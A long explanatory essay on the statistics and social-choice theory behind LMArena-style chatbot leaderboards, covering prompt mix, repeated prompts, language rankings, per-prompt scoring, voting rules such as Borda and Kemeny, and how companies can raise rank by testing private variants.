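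0.60*c* + 0.45(1 − *c*) = 0.45 + 0.15*c*

This is above 50% only when coding makes up more than a third of the prompts.

| Coding share | A's win rate | Leader on Arena's scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.5% | B by 24 points |
| 26% | 48.9% | B by 8 points |
| 33.3% | 50% | Level |
| 50% | 52.5% | A by 17 points |

The models and the voters' tastes are the same in every row. A programmer should choose A in all four rows, including the two where B ranks first on the leaderboard.

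Real models differ in this way too. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares scores on general prompts with scores on the hardest prompts from expert users, using data from December 1, 2025. On general prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1460 and Grok 4.1 scored 1465, almost an even match. On expert prompts, Opus led by 1545 to 1440, enough to win about 65% of the time. By the Arena formula, replacing about 5% of the general votes with votes on expert prompts would give the two models equal scores.

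### What visitors ask

In mid-2025, about a quarter of new prompts on Arena involved coding. The figures below come from LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which accompanied a release of about 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025. They cover votes on the site's new interface, which launched on May 27, and count each session once. The categories overlap, so a long, hard coding question counts in three of them.

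| Category | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 37.3% |
| Coding | 25.8% |
| Instruction following | 21.0% |
| More than one turn | 17.8% |
| Long prompts | 13.5% |
| Creative writing | 11.7% |
| Math | 6.9% |

The prompts came in more than 100 languages, and slightly more than half were in English.

Compared with earlier data, the shares of coding and hard prompts had risen, while those of instruction following, math and creative writing had fallen. Some of this change arose because LMArena had replaced Llama 3 70B with DeepSeek V3 as the language model that sorts prompts into categories. LMArena tested both models on prompts that four stronger models had labeled. Based on the error rates it reports, DeepSeek would put about half as many of the same prompts under instruction following as Llama would, and about 20% more under hard prompts. The two would find almost equal numbers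 of creative writing prompts, so the fall in that category probably reflects a change in the prompts themselves.

The mix moved again in May 2026, when Arena began counting votes from converted direct chats, with their longer and harder prompts.

Small changes in the mix of prompts may not matter much to most models, since Chen and colleagues found that choices between unchanged models held steady in 2024. But that finding is an average over many pairs, so some models could have gained from a change in prompts while others lost. When Bakshi and colleagues sorted prompts into 20 topics, models from one family tended to do better than their scores predicted on the same topics. A change in the number of prompts on one of these topics could therefore raise or lower the scores of several of a company's models at once.

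The prompt a model receives also depends on what came earlier in the conversation. About 30% of the votes in the 2025 data came from visitors who had already voted in the same session. Arena gives both new models the winning answer from the previous round, and they have to continue from it. Counting these later votes lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results fell much less when the previous winning answer came from another Gemini model, so part of the drop was probably due to continuing from another company's answer.

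### Repeated prompts

Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* looked for repeated prompts in 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. It converted each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treated two prompts as duplicates if their lists were similar enough. By this measure, about 75% of each day's prompts were unlike any prompt from an earlier day, and less than 1% appeared in popular benchmarks. This makes it hard for a company to prepare a model for the exact prompts it will face.

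Some of the repeats were greetings such as "hi", which made up 2.1% of the data. Others came from people testing new models with questions that older ones had gotten wrong, such as how many times the letter *r* appears in "strawberry". Such questions became much more common in the week of August 8, 2024, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o. A new model may therefore receive an unusual number of trick questions in its first days.

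The third source was people who gave the same prompt to several pairs of models in a row. Excluding a person's repeats within a day raised the share of unique prompts from 65% to 80%. Arena considers these repeats encouraging because they test more models on similar questions, but they also count one person's question and taste several times.

Arena limits copies of the most common prompts, but some topics still count more than others. Near-repeats of prompts are common. Yet Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* notes that different pairs of models almost never get the same prompt, so each pair is compared on its own set. With enough votes, chance makes these sets similar for models on the site at the same time, but not for models from different years.

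### Do languages need separate rankings?

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) argue that a single ranking hides large disagreements between groups of users, and that language explains much of this. They used 89,193 decisive votes from the 2025 release, covering 52 models and 116 languages, along with 19,375 ties. They fitted one global ranking and 388 others for particular languages, language families, tasks and combinations of these. The rankings for single languages and language families were much sharper than those for tasks such as coding, with wider gaps between models and higher probabilities for the actual winners.

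In their best-known result, Moondra and colleagues measured how many votes a ranking "covers". At the threshold they highlight, a ranking covers a vote if it gave the winning model at least a 65% chance of winning. The global ranking covered 21% of the votes. A set of five smaller rankings covered 96%, counting a vote if any of the five covered it. The researchers conclude that nearly all users fall into one of five "preference clusters".

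It is quite plausible that models rank differently in different languages, but these results are weak evidence for it.

Low coverage is normal when models are close in rating. To cover a vote at the 65% threshold, a ranking has to place the winner at least about 108 points above the loser, and many models on Arena are closer than that. If two models are 50 points apart, for example, a perfect ranking gives the favorite a 57% chance of winning, so it covers none of the votes between them.

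The figure for five rankings has the opposite problem. If five rankings each put the models in a random order, with enormous gaps between the models, each would predict the right winner with high confidence about half the time. The chance that all five were wrong about a vote would be (½)⁵, or about 3%, so together they would cover 97% of votes, slightly more than the real five did.

The five real rankings came from votes in Thai, Dutch votes on creativity, Japanese votes on math, Arabic votes on code, and Romanian votes on specialized knowledge. A vote on an English poem counts as covered if the ranking for Arabic code happens to agree with it. Nobody could have known before the vote which of the five rankings to use.

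Small groups also produce exaggerated gaps. Moondra and colleagues fitted a ranking to any group with at least 50 votes. If 50 votes are spread over 52 models, each model has about two battles, and many will have won or lost both. Like Zermelo's unbeaten master, such models have no finite score. Moondra and colleagues report that grouping by language widens the spread of scores about a hundredfold. The global ranking runs from 867 to 1144, a spread of 277 points. A spread a hundred times as wide would imply odds of about 10^69 to 1 that the top model beats the bottom one, which no chatbot's record supports.

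Moondra and colleagues scored each group's ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it, which makes small groups look more predictable than they are. Task groups tend to be much larger than language groups, since coding alone accounts for a quarter of prompts while more than 100 languages share less than half. This size difference could explain part of the difference in sharpness. They also compared language groups with random groups of votes and found the language groups sharper. That counts in the paper's favor, but the comparison is fair only if the random groups are equally small. A better test would be to fit each language's ranking to some of its votes and use it to predict the rest.

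The paper also reports that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, because another voter chose the other model in the same pair. This corresponds to an average win rate of about 64% for the more popular model in each pair, which is less disagreement than the 72% may suggest. If one model wins 64 of 100 votes, the other model's 36 wins cancel 36 of the 64, so 72 votes cancel out in total. If all the models were equally good, nearly every vote would cancel out, even if language made no difference.

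The paper says Arena's top 50 models were within 50 points of each other in May 2026, which it converts to a win rate of at most 53%. The standard formula gives 57%. The paper's conversion table uses the number *e*, about 2.718, where Arena's formula uses 10. For a gap of 100 points, the table gives 56% instead of 64%.

A 57% win rate is close, but a gap of 50 points is far too large to be chance with margins of error of 3 to 10 points, like those of the leading models in November 2026. The models are therefore not "statistically indistinguishable", the phrase used in the paper's abstract. In the paper's global ranking, the first model is 268 points above the 50th, so it should win 82% of the time by the standard formula and 66% by the paper's.

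### Separate leaderboards

The simplest remedy is to rank models separately for each kind of prompt. Arena labels prompts by category and fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes in one category at a time. In the earlier example, a coding leaderboard would put A 70 points ahead, and a leaderboard for everything else would put B 35 points ahead. Readers could then choose the leaderboard that matches their work.

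Separate leaderboards work well for large categories, but narrow ones get too few votes. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*: SQL, a language for querying databases, accounted for 0.6% of Arena's prompts. They estimate that a stable ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes. Collecting that many for SQL would require around a million votes overall and take months. A leaderboard for one kind of SQL query would take even longer.

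Someone also has to define the categories. When LMArena changed its labeling model, one category shrank by roughly half without any change in what people asked. A reader who uses a chatbot for both coding and writing letters still has to decide how much weight to give each.

Separate sites can also narrow the range of prompts. The French government runs an arena that collects prompts and votes in French, and it has published a Bradley-Terry leaderboard since November 2025. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the project, cautions that the ranking depends on who chooses to take part and what they ask, and calls the positions "indicative rather than definitive". Limiting a site to one language still leaves open how much each kind of task, such as writing poetry or working with spreadsheets, should count in the ranking.

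### A leaderboard for every prompt

Prompt-to-Leaderboard avoids fixed categories by predicting a separate set of scores for each prompt. Its formula is the Bradley-Terry formula, except that the scores now depend on the prompt:

log-odds(A beats B on this prompt) = A's score on this prompt − B's score on this prompt

Frick and colleagues took a small language model and replaced its last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that produces a score for each of 130 chatbots. They trained it on up to 1.5 million Arena votes. For each vote, the model calculated the two chatbots' scores using the prompt but not their answers, and training adjusted the model to make the actual result more probable. It could still estimate scores for a rare kind of SQL query because it had been trained on votes on similar prompts.

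Prompt-to-Leaderboard tests its method on 41,507 votes held out of training. An ordinary leaderboard forecast these votes better than giving every outcome the same probability did, and the best version of the method improved on the ordinary leaderboard by several times that margin. Because these forecasts were for new votes, they are stronger evidence that prompts affect which model wins than the sharp rankings in Moondra and colleagues' paper.

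Frick and colleagues also used the scores to build a router, a program that sends each prompt to the chatbot with the highest predicted score. It sent many math prompts to OpenAI's o1 and many creative ones to an experimental Gemini model. They tested four versions of the router on Arena in January 2025, and all four scored higher than any of the 34 chatbots the router could choose from. The best version scored 1389, against 1364 for the best single chatbot, a lead that corresponds to winning about 54% of the time.

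The four routers received 8,616 votes. If these were evenly divided, each router's margin of error was about 15 points, so the exact size of the lead is uncertain. The second-smallest version scored best, which Frick and colleagues think was probably luck. The advantage also held on LiveBench, which uses 1,000 questions with checkable answers instead of votes. The largest version did better there than every chatbot in the smaller group it chose from.

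To rank models for a particular user, the method predicts the results of many imaginary battles on that user's past prompts, then fits one ordinary set of scores to the predictions. In the two categories tested, Chinese and math, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to come close to the best match the training data allowed.

The user still has to decide which prompts to include and how much weight to give each one. Equal weights, the obvious choice, may not suit someone who has asked for fifty dinner recipes and help with one tax return but cares more about the tax return. The predictions are also based on votes from Arena's users, so if those voters miss errors in tax advice, the scores for tax questions won't reflect those errors.

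### Making copies count once

Liu, Gemp and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to stop repeated prompts from affecting the ranking at all. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), they first simulated developers who each release a model designed to get the highest Elo rating. When the starting prompts happened to favor one skill, the models specialized in it at the expense of others, because a rating that averages over prompts rises most when a model improves on the most common ones.

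One alternative treats evaluation as a game with three players. One player chooses a prompt, the second chooses a model called the king, and the third chooses a rival called the rebel. The king's player wants its model to give the better answer, and the rebel's player wants the opposite. The prompt player scores when one answer is clearly better, whichever model gave it. The ratings come from an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A model's rating is the amount the king's player would gain or lose by switching to it.

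Copying a prompt gives the prompt player nothing new to choose, but it can affect which equilibrium is picked when a game has several. A common way of picking one starts by giving every option equal weight. With one prompt about poetry and nine copies of one about coding, coding would start with 90% of the weight. Liu and colleagues developed a measure that divides a single share among copies of the same prompt, so poetry and coding would each start with half.

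They tested this on 500 prompts and 17 models, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. Then they added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro had done badly. After 250 copies, the model's Elo rank had fallen well below first, but it stayed first in the new system even after 500. The test shows how the two methods respond to copies, but it doesn't establish which model was best, because the judge may favor its own answers.

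The guarantee applies only to exact copies, although the ranking changed fairly little when Liu and colleagues tried near-copies. The method also needs a result for every pair of models on every prompt. Their test used eight judgments for each result, or about 544,000 in total. Arena usually has one vote on one pair for each prompt, so it would have to fill in nearly all the other results with predictions or AI judges.

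Removing the effect of repetition isn't always desirable. If a company floods the site with prompts that suit its model, a tactic that *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) examines, the copies should count for little. But if 10,000 people each need help with a cover letter, their requests are a good reason to give cover letters more weight. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring repeated votes goes against the usual purpose of voting rules.

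Their method also replaces the visitors' weighting of prompts with the designers'. Because the prompt player is rewarded for separating models, the ranking depends mostly on prompts that distinguish the strongest ones. A request that all the leading models handle equally well gets little weight, however common it is. Rewarding the prompt player for something else, such as choosing questions people ask often, could produce a different ranking from the same answers.

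## What happens to disagreement when votes are pooled

A leaderboard that pools people's votes has to settle their disagreements as well as measure quality, so it is a kind of election with models as the candidates. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematicians Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet proposed rival ways of counting votes. Arena chose the Bradley-Terry model and so ended up with a method close to Borda's.

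### A majority favorite in second place

Suppose 55% of voters rank three models in the order A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. Everyone votes according to their own ranking, and all three pairs meet equally often. The last column shows what the fitted Bradley-Terry scores forecast:

| Pair | Actual votes | Bradley-Terry forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% to 45% | 37% to 63% |
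| A against C | 55% to 45% | 73% to 27% |
| B against C | 100% to 0% | 82% to 18% |

A wins 55% of its battles against B and 55% against C. B still ranks 92 points above A because it wins every battle against C, which raises its average win rate to 72.5%, compared with 55% for A.

A candidate that beats each rival head to head is called the Condorcet winner, and Elo can fail to rank it first. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five voters. Two rank the candidates A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B. C is the Condorcet winner, beating each rival by three votes to two, but an Elo fit puts A first.

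If C leaves the leaderboard in the first example, A leads B by 35 points, although nobody has changed their mind about either. When the order of two candidates depends on whether a third is running, voting theorists call it dependence on irrelevant alternatives. A also leads if C stays but voters compare B and C less than an eighth as often as each of the other pairs, unless weights like Arena's correct for the uneven pairing.

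It's debatable whether C is irrelevant. B is everyone's first or second choice, while 45% of voters put A last, so an office that needs one chatbot for all its staff might sensibly pick B. Without C, the votes wouldn't show this. Even with C, they show it only crudely, since a voter who places C between B and A may still find all three about equally good. The result also depends on which models companies enter. No voter places A between B and C, so C could be a weaker version of B, and B's maker could gain by entering it on purpose.

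### Why the fit ranks like a Borda count

With three candidates, Borda's rule gives two points for each voter's first choice, one for the second and none for the last. In an example with 100 voters, A gets 110 points, B 145 and C 45. A candidate gets one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival, so its total equals the number of wins it would have if every voter compared every pair. Ranking by Borda count is therefore the same as ranking by average win rate.

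*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley-Terry model fit to mixed voters ranks competitors by their total wins. The proof uses Zermelo's condition that each competitor's predicted wins must add up to its actual wins. Suppose B had more wins than A but no higher a score. The model would then predict no more wins for B than for A against any opponent, so B's predicted total would be no higher than A's. But the predicted totals must match the actual ones, and B's actual total is higher, so B must have the higher score.

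The proof assumes unlimited votes, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and freedom to give each candidate any score. Arena meets these conditions only roughly. Its weighting approximates an even spread of pairs, but some models can never be paired with each other, and style control adds terms that the proof doesn't cover. Arena's ranking is best thought of as an approximate Borda count.

The result applies to more than disagreement between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects votes but isn't included in the fitted model, such as the voter's identity or the standard they judged by. One person who wants short answers at work and long ones at home also produces a mixture of preferences.

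A well-known weakness of Borda counts is that voters can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the example, A's supporters prefer B to C, but they could vote for C over B to lower B's score. If more than 35 of every 100 voters did this, B would fall below A. Arena makes this harder by hiding the models' names until after the vote.

Pooled votes also don't measure how strong each voter's preference is. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college applications. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of benefit each because the information wastes their time, and the other 20% gain 20 units each because they can now afford college. The average user gains 3.2 units, but the vote is 80 to 20 against mentioning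 the grant.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited votes. Numerical ratings could make this possible if people gave them honestly and on a shared scale. But a system that weighs how strongly people feel could end up serving whoever holds the most extreme preferences.

### Two electorates with identical results

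Pooled votes also don't show whether disagreement is scattered across the population or concentrated in one group. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary electorates and six models, *a* to *f*.

In the first electorate, 60% of voters rank the models from *a* to *f*, and 40% rank them in the reverse order. The second has ten equal groups, each with its own ranking. Half of its voters rank *a* first, 30% *b* and 20% *c*, and everyone ranks *f* fourth. For every pair of models, 60% of voters in each electorate prefer the alphabetically earlier one, so Bradley-Terry ranks the models from *a* to *f* in both.

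For 40% of people in the first electorate, the top three models are the three they like least. Everyone in the second electorate has their favorite among the top three.

An analyst could tell the electorates apart by collecting several votes from each person, but not by adding single votes from new people. In the first electorate, everyone who prefers *a* to *b* also prefers *e* to *f*, while in the second, only half of those who prefer *a* to *b* do. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't use these links because it treats every vote as independent.

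Haghtalab and colleagues borrow a test from research on electing committees. A set of *k* models is *locally stable* if, for every model outside it, at most 1/*k* of voters prefer that model to all *k* members. In the first electorate, the top three models, *a*, *b* and *c*, fail the test because 40% of voters, more than a third, prefer *f* to all of them. Replacing *c* with *f* makes the set stable. A ranking passes if its top two, its top three and every longer list from the top pass.

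Model *f* would now rank above *c*, although 60% of voters prefer *c*. A high rank would mean that a model serves people whom the models above it serve badly, and readers could no longer assume that it beats the models below it.

The method picks models in rounds, about half of the set in the first round, a quarter in the next, and so on. After each round, sampled users compare the chosen models with other sets that the method could have picked. Users drop out once they like their favorite chosen model at least as much as their favorite in each of about a quarter of those other sets. The next round chooses models only for the remaining users, who number at most about a quarter of those in the previous round.

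The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than the test. For a set of *k* models, it allows up to about 16/*k* of users to prefer some outside model, and for a full ranking the limit rises to about 64/*k*. A share can't exceed 100%, so the guarantee for a full ranking rules out nothing within the top 64 places. The evidence that the method works in practice therefore comes from simulations, where it did far better.

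For the simulation based on Arena, Haghtalab and colleagues took 20 leading models from the 2025 data and fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking to each of the 20 largest prompt categories. They gave each simulated user a randomly altered copy of one category's ranking. The pooled Bradley-Terry ranking failed the test for its top four and top five when the alterations were small, and only for its top five when they were moderate. Two versions of the new method passed for lists of every length.

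The category rankings suggest why the pooled ranking failed local stability, and the reason is less worrying than in the first electorate. Two categories, which together held 30% of the simulated users, ranked an early preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro first, but the pooled ranking put it sixth. However, these two categories' second choices, the finished Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of ChatGPT-4o, were first and second in the pooled ranking. Local stability does not measure how little most of these users would lose by getting their second choice. The simulation also gives each user one fixed ranking, while real visitors may ask for code one day and a poem the next.

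The new method needs more from each voter. These figures come from single runs with 20 models:

| Task | Users | Median comparisons per user | Most by one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a top five | 18,540 | 38 | 98 |
| Rank all 20, with the guarantee | 39,080 | 24 | 95 |
| Rank all 20, without it | 74,150 | 5 | 45 |

Comparing every pair would take each user 190 votes, so all three are large reductions. But Arena's 2024 log averaged fewer than four votes per network address. Volunteers might realistically make five comparisons each, but 24 would probably require a paid panel. The method also has to choose each user's pairs based on their earlier votes, so nobody can simply run it on Arena's existing votes.

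### Other ways to count

Several rules, including Copeland's and Kemeny's, always put a Condorcet winner first if there is one. Copeland's rule ranks candidates by how many rivals each one beats by majority vote. Kemeny's rule (also called Kemeny-Young) picks the order that contradicts the fewest individual preferences. In the A, B, C example, the 100 voters have 300 pairwise preferences in total. The order A, B, C contradicts 90 of them, B, A, C contradicts 100, and B, C, A contradicts 110, so Kemeny's rule selects A, B, C.

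| Rule | What it guarantees | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | A forecast for any connected pair, from few votes | A Condorcet winner may not come first |
| Copeland | A Condorcet winner comes first | The size of each majority |
| Kemeny | A Condorcet winner comes first, and the order has the fewest contradictions | Fast computation with many models |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | A Condorcet winner comes first in the best fit | Certainty of finding that fit, and forecasts of win rates |
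| Maximal lottery | No rival wins more than half the time against it, on average | A ranking |

Copeland's rule treats a 51–49 win the same as a 99–1 win, so it needs accurate results for every pair. If Arena's votes were spread evenly, each pair would get about 100, and a model that 52% of voters prefer would still get fewer votes than its opponent about 31% of the time.

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes Kemeny's rule as the only rule that puts Condorcet winners first, treats all candidates alike and is consistent. Consistency means, roughly, that if two groups of voters separately arrive at the same ranking, the combined group does too. But nobody knows a method that finds the best order quickly in every case, and 16 candidates already have about 21 trillion possible orders. Arena's 427 models have about 10^939.

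Lanctot and colleagues' Soft Condorcet Optimization is a faster approximation. It gives each model a rating and adds a penalty for every preference that the ratings contradict. The penalty levels off at 1 as the rating gap grows, so in the example A can be rated far above C with little added penalty. Under Bradley-Terry, the penalty for contradicting the 45% who prefer C to A keeps growing with the gap, which keeps A's rating lower.

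The approximation can get stuck on ratings that aren't the best. On thousands of real sets of votes with up to 500 candidates, Lanctot and colleagues found that it put an existing Condorcet winner first in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the number of candidates. Above 500 candidates, the figure fell to 56%. They also ranked 52,958 players of the seven-player board game Diplomacy and tested the ranking on games not used to fit it. The ranking got 8.10 of the 21 pairs of players in a typical game wrong, against 8.34 for Elo, a fairly small gain.

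In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design similar penalties for training reward models, which learn from human comparisons to score answers. One penalty imitates Kemeny's rule and the other Copeland's. They prove that the Copeland version gets the direction of any single pair right, but that isn't enough to reproduce Copeland's rule with three or more options. At its sharpest, this version's penalty for going against a majority is proportional to the size of that majority, as in Kemeny's rule, whereas Copeland's rule ignores the size.

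*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers replacing the ranking with a maximal lottery, which gives each model a probability. The probabilities are chosen so that a model drawn with them wins at least half the time against any rival. A Condorcet winner gets 100%, and in rock-paper-scissors each option gets a third. If someone adds an exact copy of a model, the two copies share the original's probability and the other models' probabilities stay the same. This is a form of what *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) calls independence of clones.

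However, a small change in the mix of voters can change the lottery sharply. Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose a version that maximizes the win rate for the worst-served group. When they grouped Arena's voters by the language of their prompts, the ordinary lottery assigned all its probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the new version divided it among four models from four companies.

All of these rules need a way to handle elections with no Condorcet winner. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) studies voters who rank the options at random. The chance of a cycle among three options stays above zero however many people vote, and is about 9% for a large electorate. With many options, a cycle becomes almost certain. Real voters share many tastes, though, and *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* found a Condorcet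 winner in Arena's text, image-generation, vision and search data.

Without cycles, Copeland's and Kemeny's rules order every pair as the majority does, so a third candidate can't change the order of the other two, though it can when there are cycles. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule for ranking three or more candidates has a flaw of this kind, unless it lets one voter decide everything or can overrule a unanimous preference.

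### The case for Bradley-Terry

The reversal in the A, B, C example requires organized disagreement, and there is little sign of such disagreement at the top of Arena. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the maximal lottery's choice, also came first in the Bradley-Terry rankings that Haghtalab and colleagues calculated from their simulated voters. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) applied Copeland's rule and a ranking based on maximal lotteries to early Arena data on 20 models. GPT-4 beat all 19 rivals, and the two rules produced the same first six places. The largest difference was in the placing of the small model Koala 13B, which came tenth under one rule and seventh under the other.

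Bradley-Terry also needs far less data than Copeland's rule, because it doesn't need a reliable result for every pair. A new model can join after facing only a few opponents and still get a rating with a usable margin of error. The fit has a single best solution, which a computer can reliably find. Even Lanctot and colleagues, who propose a rival method, credit Elo with being simple, easy to update after one game, and able to forecast the result of any pairing.

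These are good reasons to keep Bradley-Terry as the default, as long as readers take a score as a measure of how well a model does on average against the others. With enough votes in the A, B, C example, B's 92-point lead would have a margin of error close to zero, even though most voters prefer A. Arena could easily check for this among the top ten models by collecting extra votes on the pairs they form, since there are only 45.

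### What would make it the public's view

Arena's ranking reflects the preferences of whoever voted. To call it the public's view, Arena would first have to define the public, perhaps as the adults of one country or everyone who uses a chatbot. Pollsters recruit a sample and weight the answers to match the population on traits such as age and region, so they need to know those traits for each respondent. Moondra and colleagues note that Arena's 2025 release doesn't identify voters at all.

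Khalaf and colleagues also used HUMAINE, a dataset of comparisons from different demographic groups. It let them check how well a choice of models served each ethnic group, which isn't possible with Arena's data. Arena could ask its visitors for demographic details, but some would leave rather than answer, and weighting the votes can't supply the views of people who never visit.

Each person would also need equal weight. Suppose the most active 1% of voters, who cast 22% of the votes in Chen and colleagues' closest analysis, prefer model A to model B 70% of the time, and everyone else prefers A only 48% of the time. A wins 52.8% of the votes. If each person counted once, A would win 48.2% and lose. The program can easily correct this by dividing each vote's weight by the number of votes that person cast. Recognizing the same person across visits and devices is harder, and probably means asking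 people to sign in.

Votes also don't include reasons. Siththaranjan and colleagues show how much this can matter, using a set of comparisons from Anthropic. Raters chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

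| Training votes | Preferred the harmful answer |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% |
| Both | 25.1% |

The pooled result is a compromise that matches neither set of instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues could explain it because they knew which question each rater had answered. They also trained models that estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. The estimated share of variation due to hidden context was much higher on the pooled votes, so a leaderboard's operators could use a similar method to flag disagreement even without knowing its cause.

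To find the cause of a 55–45 split, Arena could ask a small sample of voters why they chose the answer they did. If many had missed a wrong date, a fact-check would resolve the split. If some wanted a quick answer and others a full explanation, Arena would do better to report both preferences than to announce one winner.

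## How companies can gain rank without a better model

Everything described so far would affect the ranking even if each company entered one model and left it alone. But a high rank brings publicity, customers and investment, so companies have good reason to do more. They can choose which models to enter, how many to test first and which results to publish, and some of these choices raise a model's rank without improving it.

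### The best of several equal entries

A model's Arena score is its true score, the one it would get with unlimited votes, plus a random error. At Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes, the standard error is about 11 points. Suppose a company tests ten identical copies of a model, each with its own 1,000 votes. On average, the highest-scoring copy will score 1.54 standard errors, or about 17 points, above the true score.

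| Identical copies tested | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 13 points |
| 10 | 17 points |
| 27 | 22 points |
| 50 | 25 points |

The first few copies add the most points, and going from 10 to 50 adds only 8. More votes per copy reduce the excess, because it is proportional to the standard error. With 4,000 votes per copy, every figure in the table would be half as large.

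Companies usually test variants that differ, so part of the gain is real. If the true scores of ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, the variant with the best test score will appear about 35 points above the group's average. About 27 of those points reflect voters' real preference for that model, and the other 8 are luck.

### Private variants

Arena lets companies test unreleased models under code names and doesn't require the results to be made public. Singh, Nan and colleagues counted these private variants for *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), using battles they collected from the site between January and March 2025. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on the vision leaderboard. Google had 10, the startup Reka had one, and academic labs had none. A company could test all its variants and publish only the score of the one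 it chose to release.

Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of their own models appeared in fewer battles than they expected.

They also point to how quickly first place changed hands. A Gemini model took the lead on November 14, 2024, a version of ChatGPT-4o took it on November 20, and another Gemini model took it the next day. Companies seldom finish two new models in a week, so Google had probably been testing several at once.

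LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denies that big companies got special treatment. It says any company could test as many variants as the site had room for, and large labs tested more because they built more models. LMArena also says it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models from January 2025 onward, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

The two sides also disagree about whether this policy was secret, which matters because a small lab couldn't use an option it didn't know about. LMArena had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024. But in its reply, it promised that a future version of the rules would state explicitly that every company may test several variants, which suggests the earlier rules left this unclear.

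### How large is the gain?

Singh and colleagues simulated a company that tests several model variants and keeps the best. In one passage they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objected that these numbers depend on how much the simulated scores vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily.

LMArena has a good point. For the best of 10 variants to score 100 points above average, the scores must have a standard deviation of about 65 points, six times the chance error at 1,000 votes. For the best of 20 to score 50 points above average, the standard deviation must be about 27 points. Scores that vary this much must come from models that really differ, so most of the gain is real.

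LMArena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Luck alone would produce a similar gain, since the best of 50 identical models with 3,000 votes each would score about 14 points too high. LMArena calls such gains minimal, but 11 points would have moved the text model ranked eighth in mid-November 2026 up to third.

Singh and colleagues also ran two tests on the live site. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. They then entered two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both candidates for release. Those versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

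LMArena correctly replied that the gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise, since their confidence intervals overlap. Identical models with intervals this wide would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from this noise, so the overlap doesn't answer the criticism. The two larger models differed by 38 points, and chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did like one more than the other.

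LMArena's better argument is that the effect of luck shrinks as new votes arrive. If the best of ten identical variants is rated 17 points too high after 1,000 test votes, the excess falls to about 6 points after 2,000 new votes and to below 1 point after 19,000 new votes. The advantage is largest around the launch, when companies most want a good rank to announce.

The excess fades only gradually if the test votes stay in the total. The excess would disappear at once if Arena discarded those votes at launch and started again. A new score would take a short time to arrive, but I think the wait would be worth it.

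### Prompts and retired models

Private testing also gives companies data. A company that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt Arena sends there, and each extra variant brings more of them. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Old prompts can be useful preparation for new ones, since 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. (Singh and colleagues also trained models on Arena data to measure the benefit, an experiment whose relevance LMArena disputes.)

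"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%. It estimates that the 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 29.7% between them, and that 41 other models, which were fully open-source, had received 8.9%.

LMArena replied that open models made up 40.9% of the total, and that the paper's lower figure left out models such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Much of the dispute is about what counts as "open", since the paper's figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's number. Under either definition, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had 62.8% of the data, 68 times as much as Stanford, Princeton, UC Berkeley and the nonprofit lab Allen AI combined.

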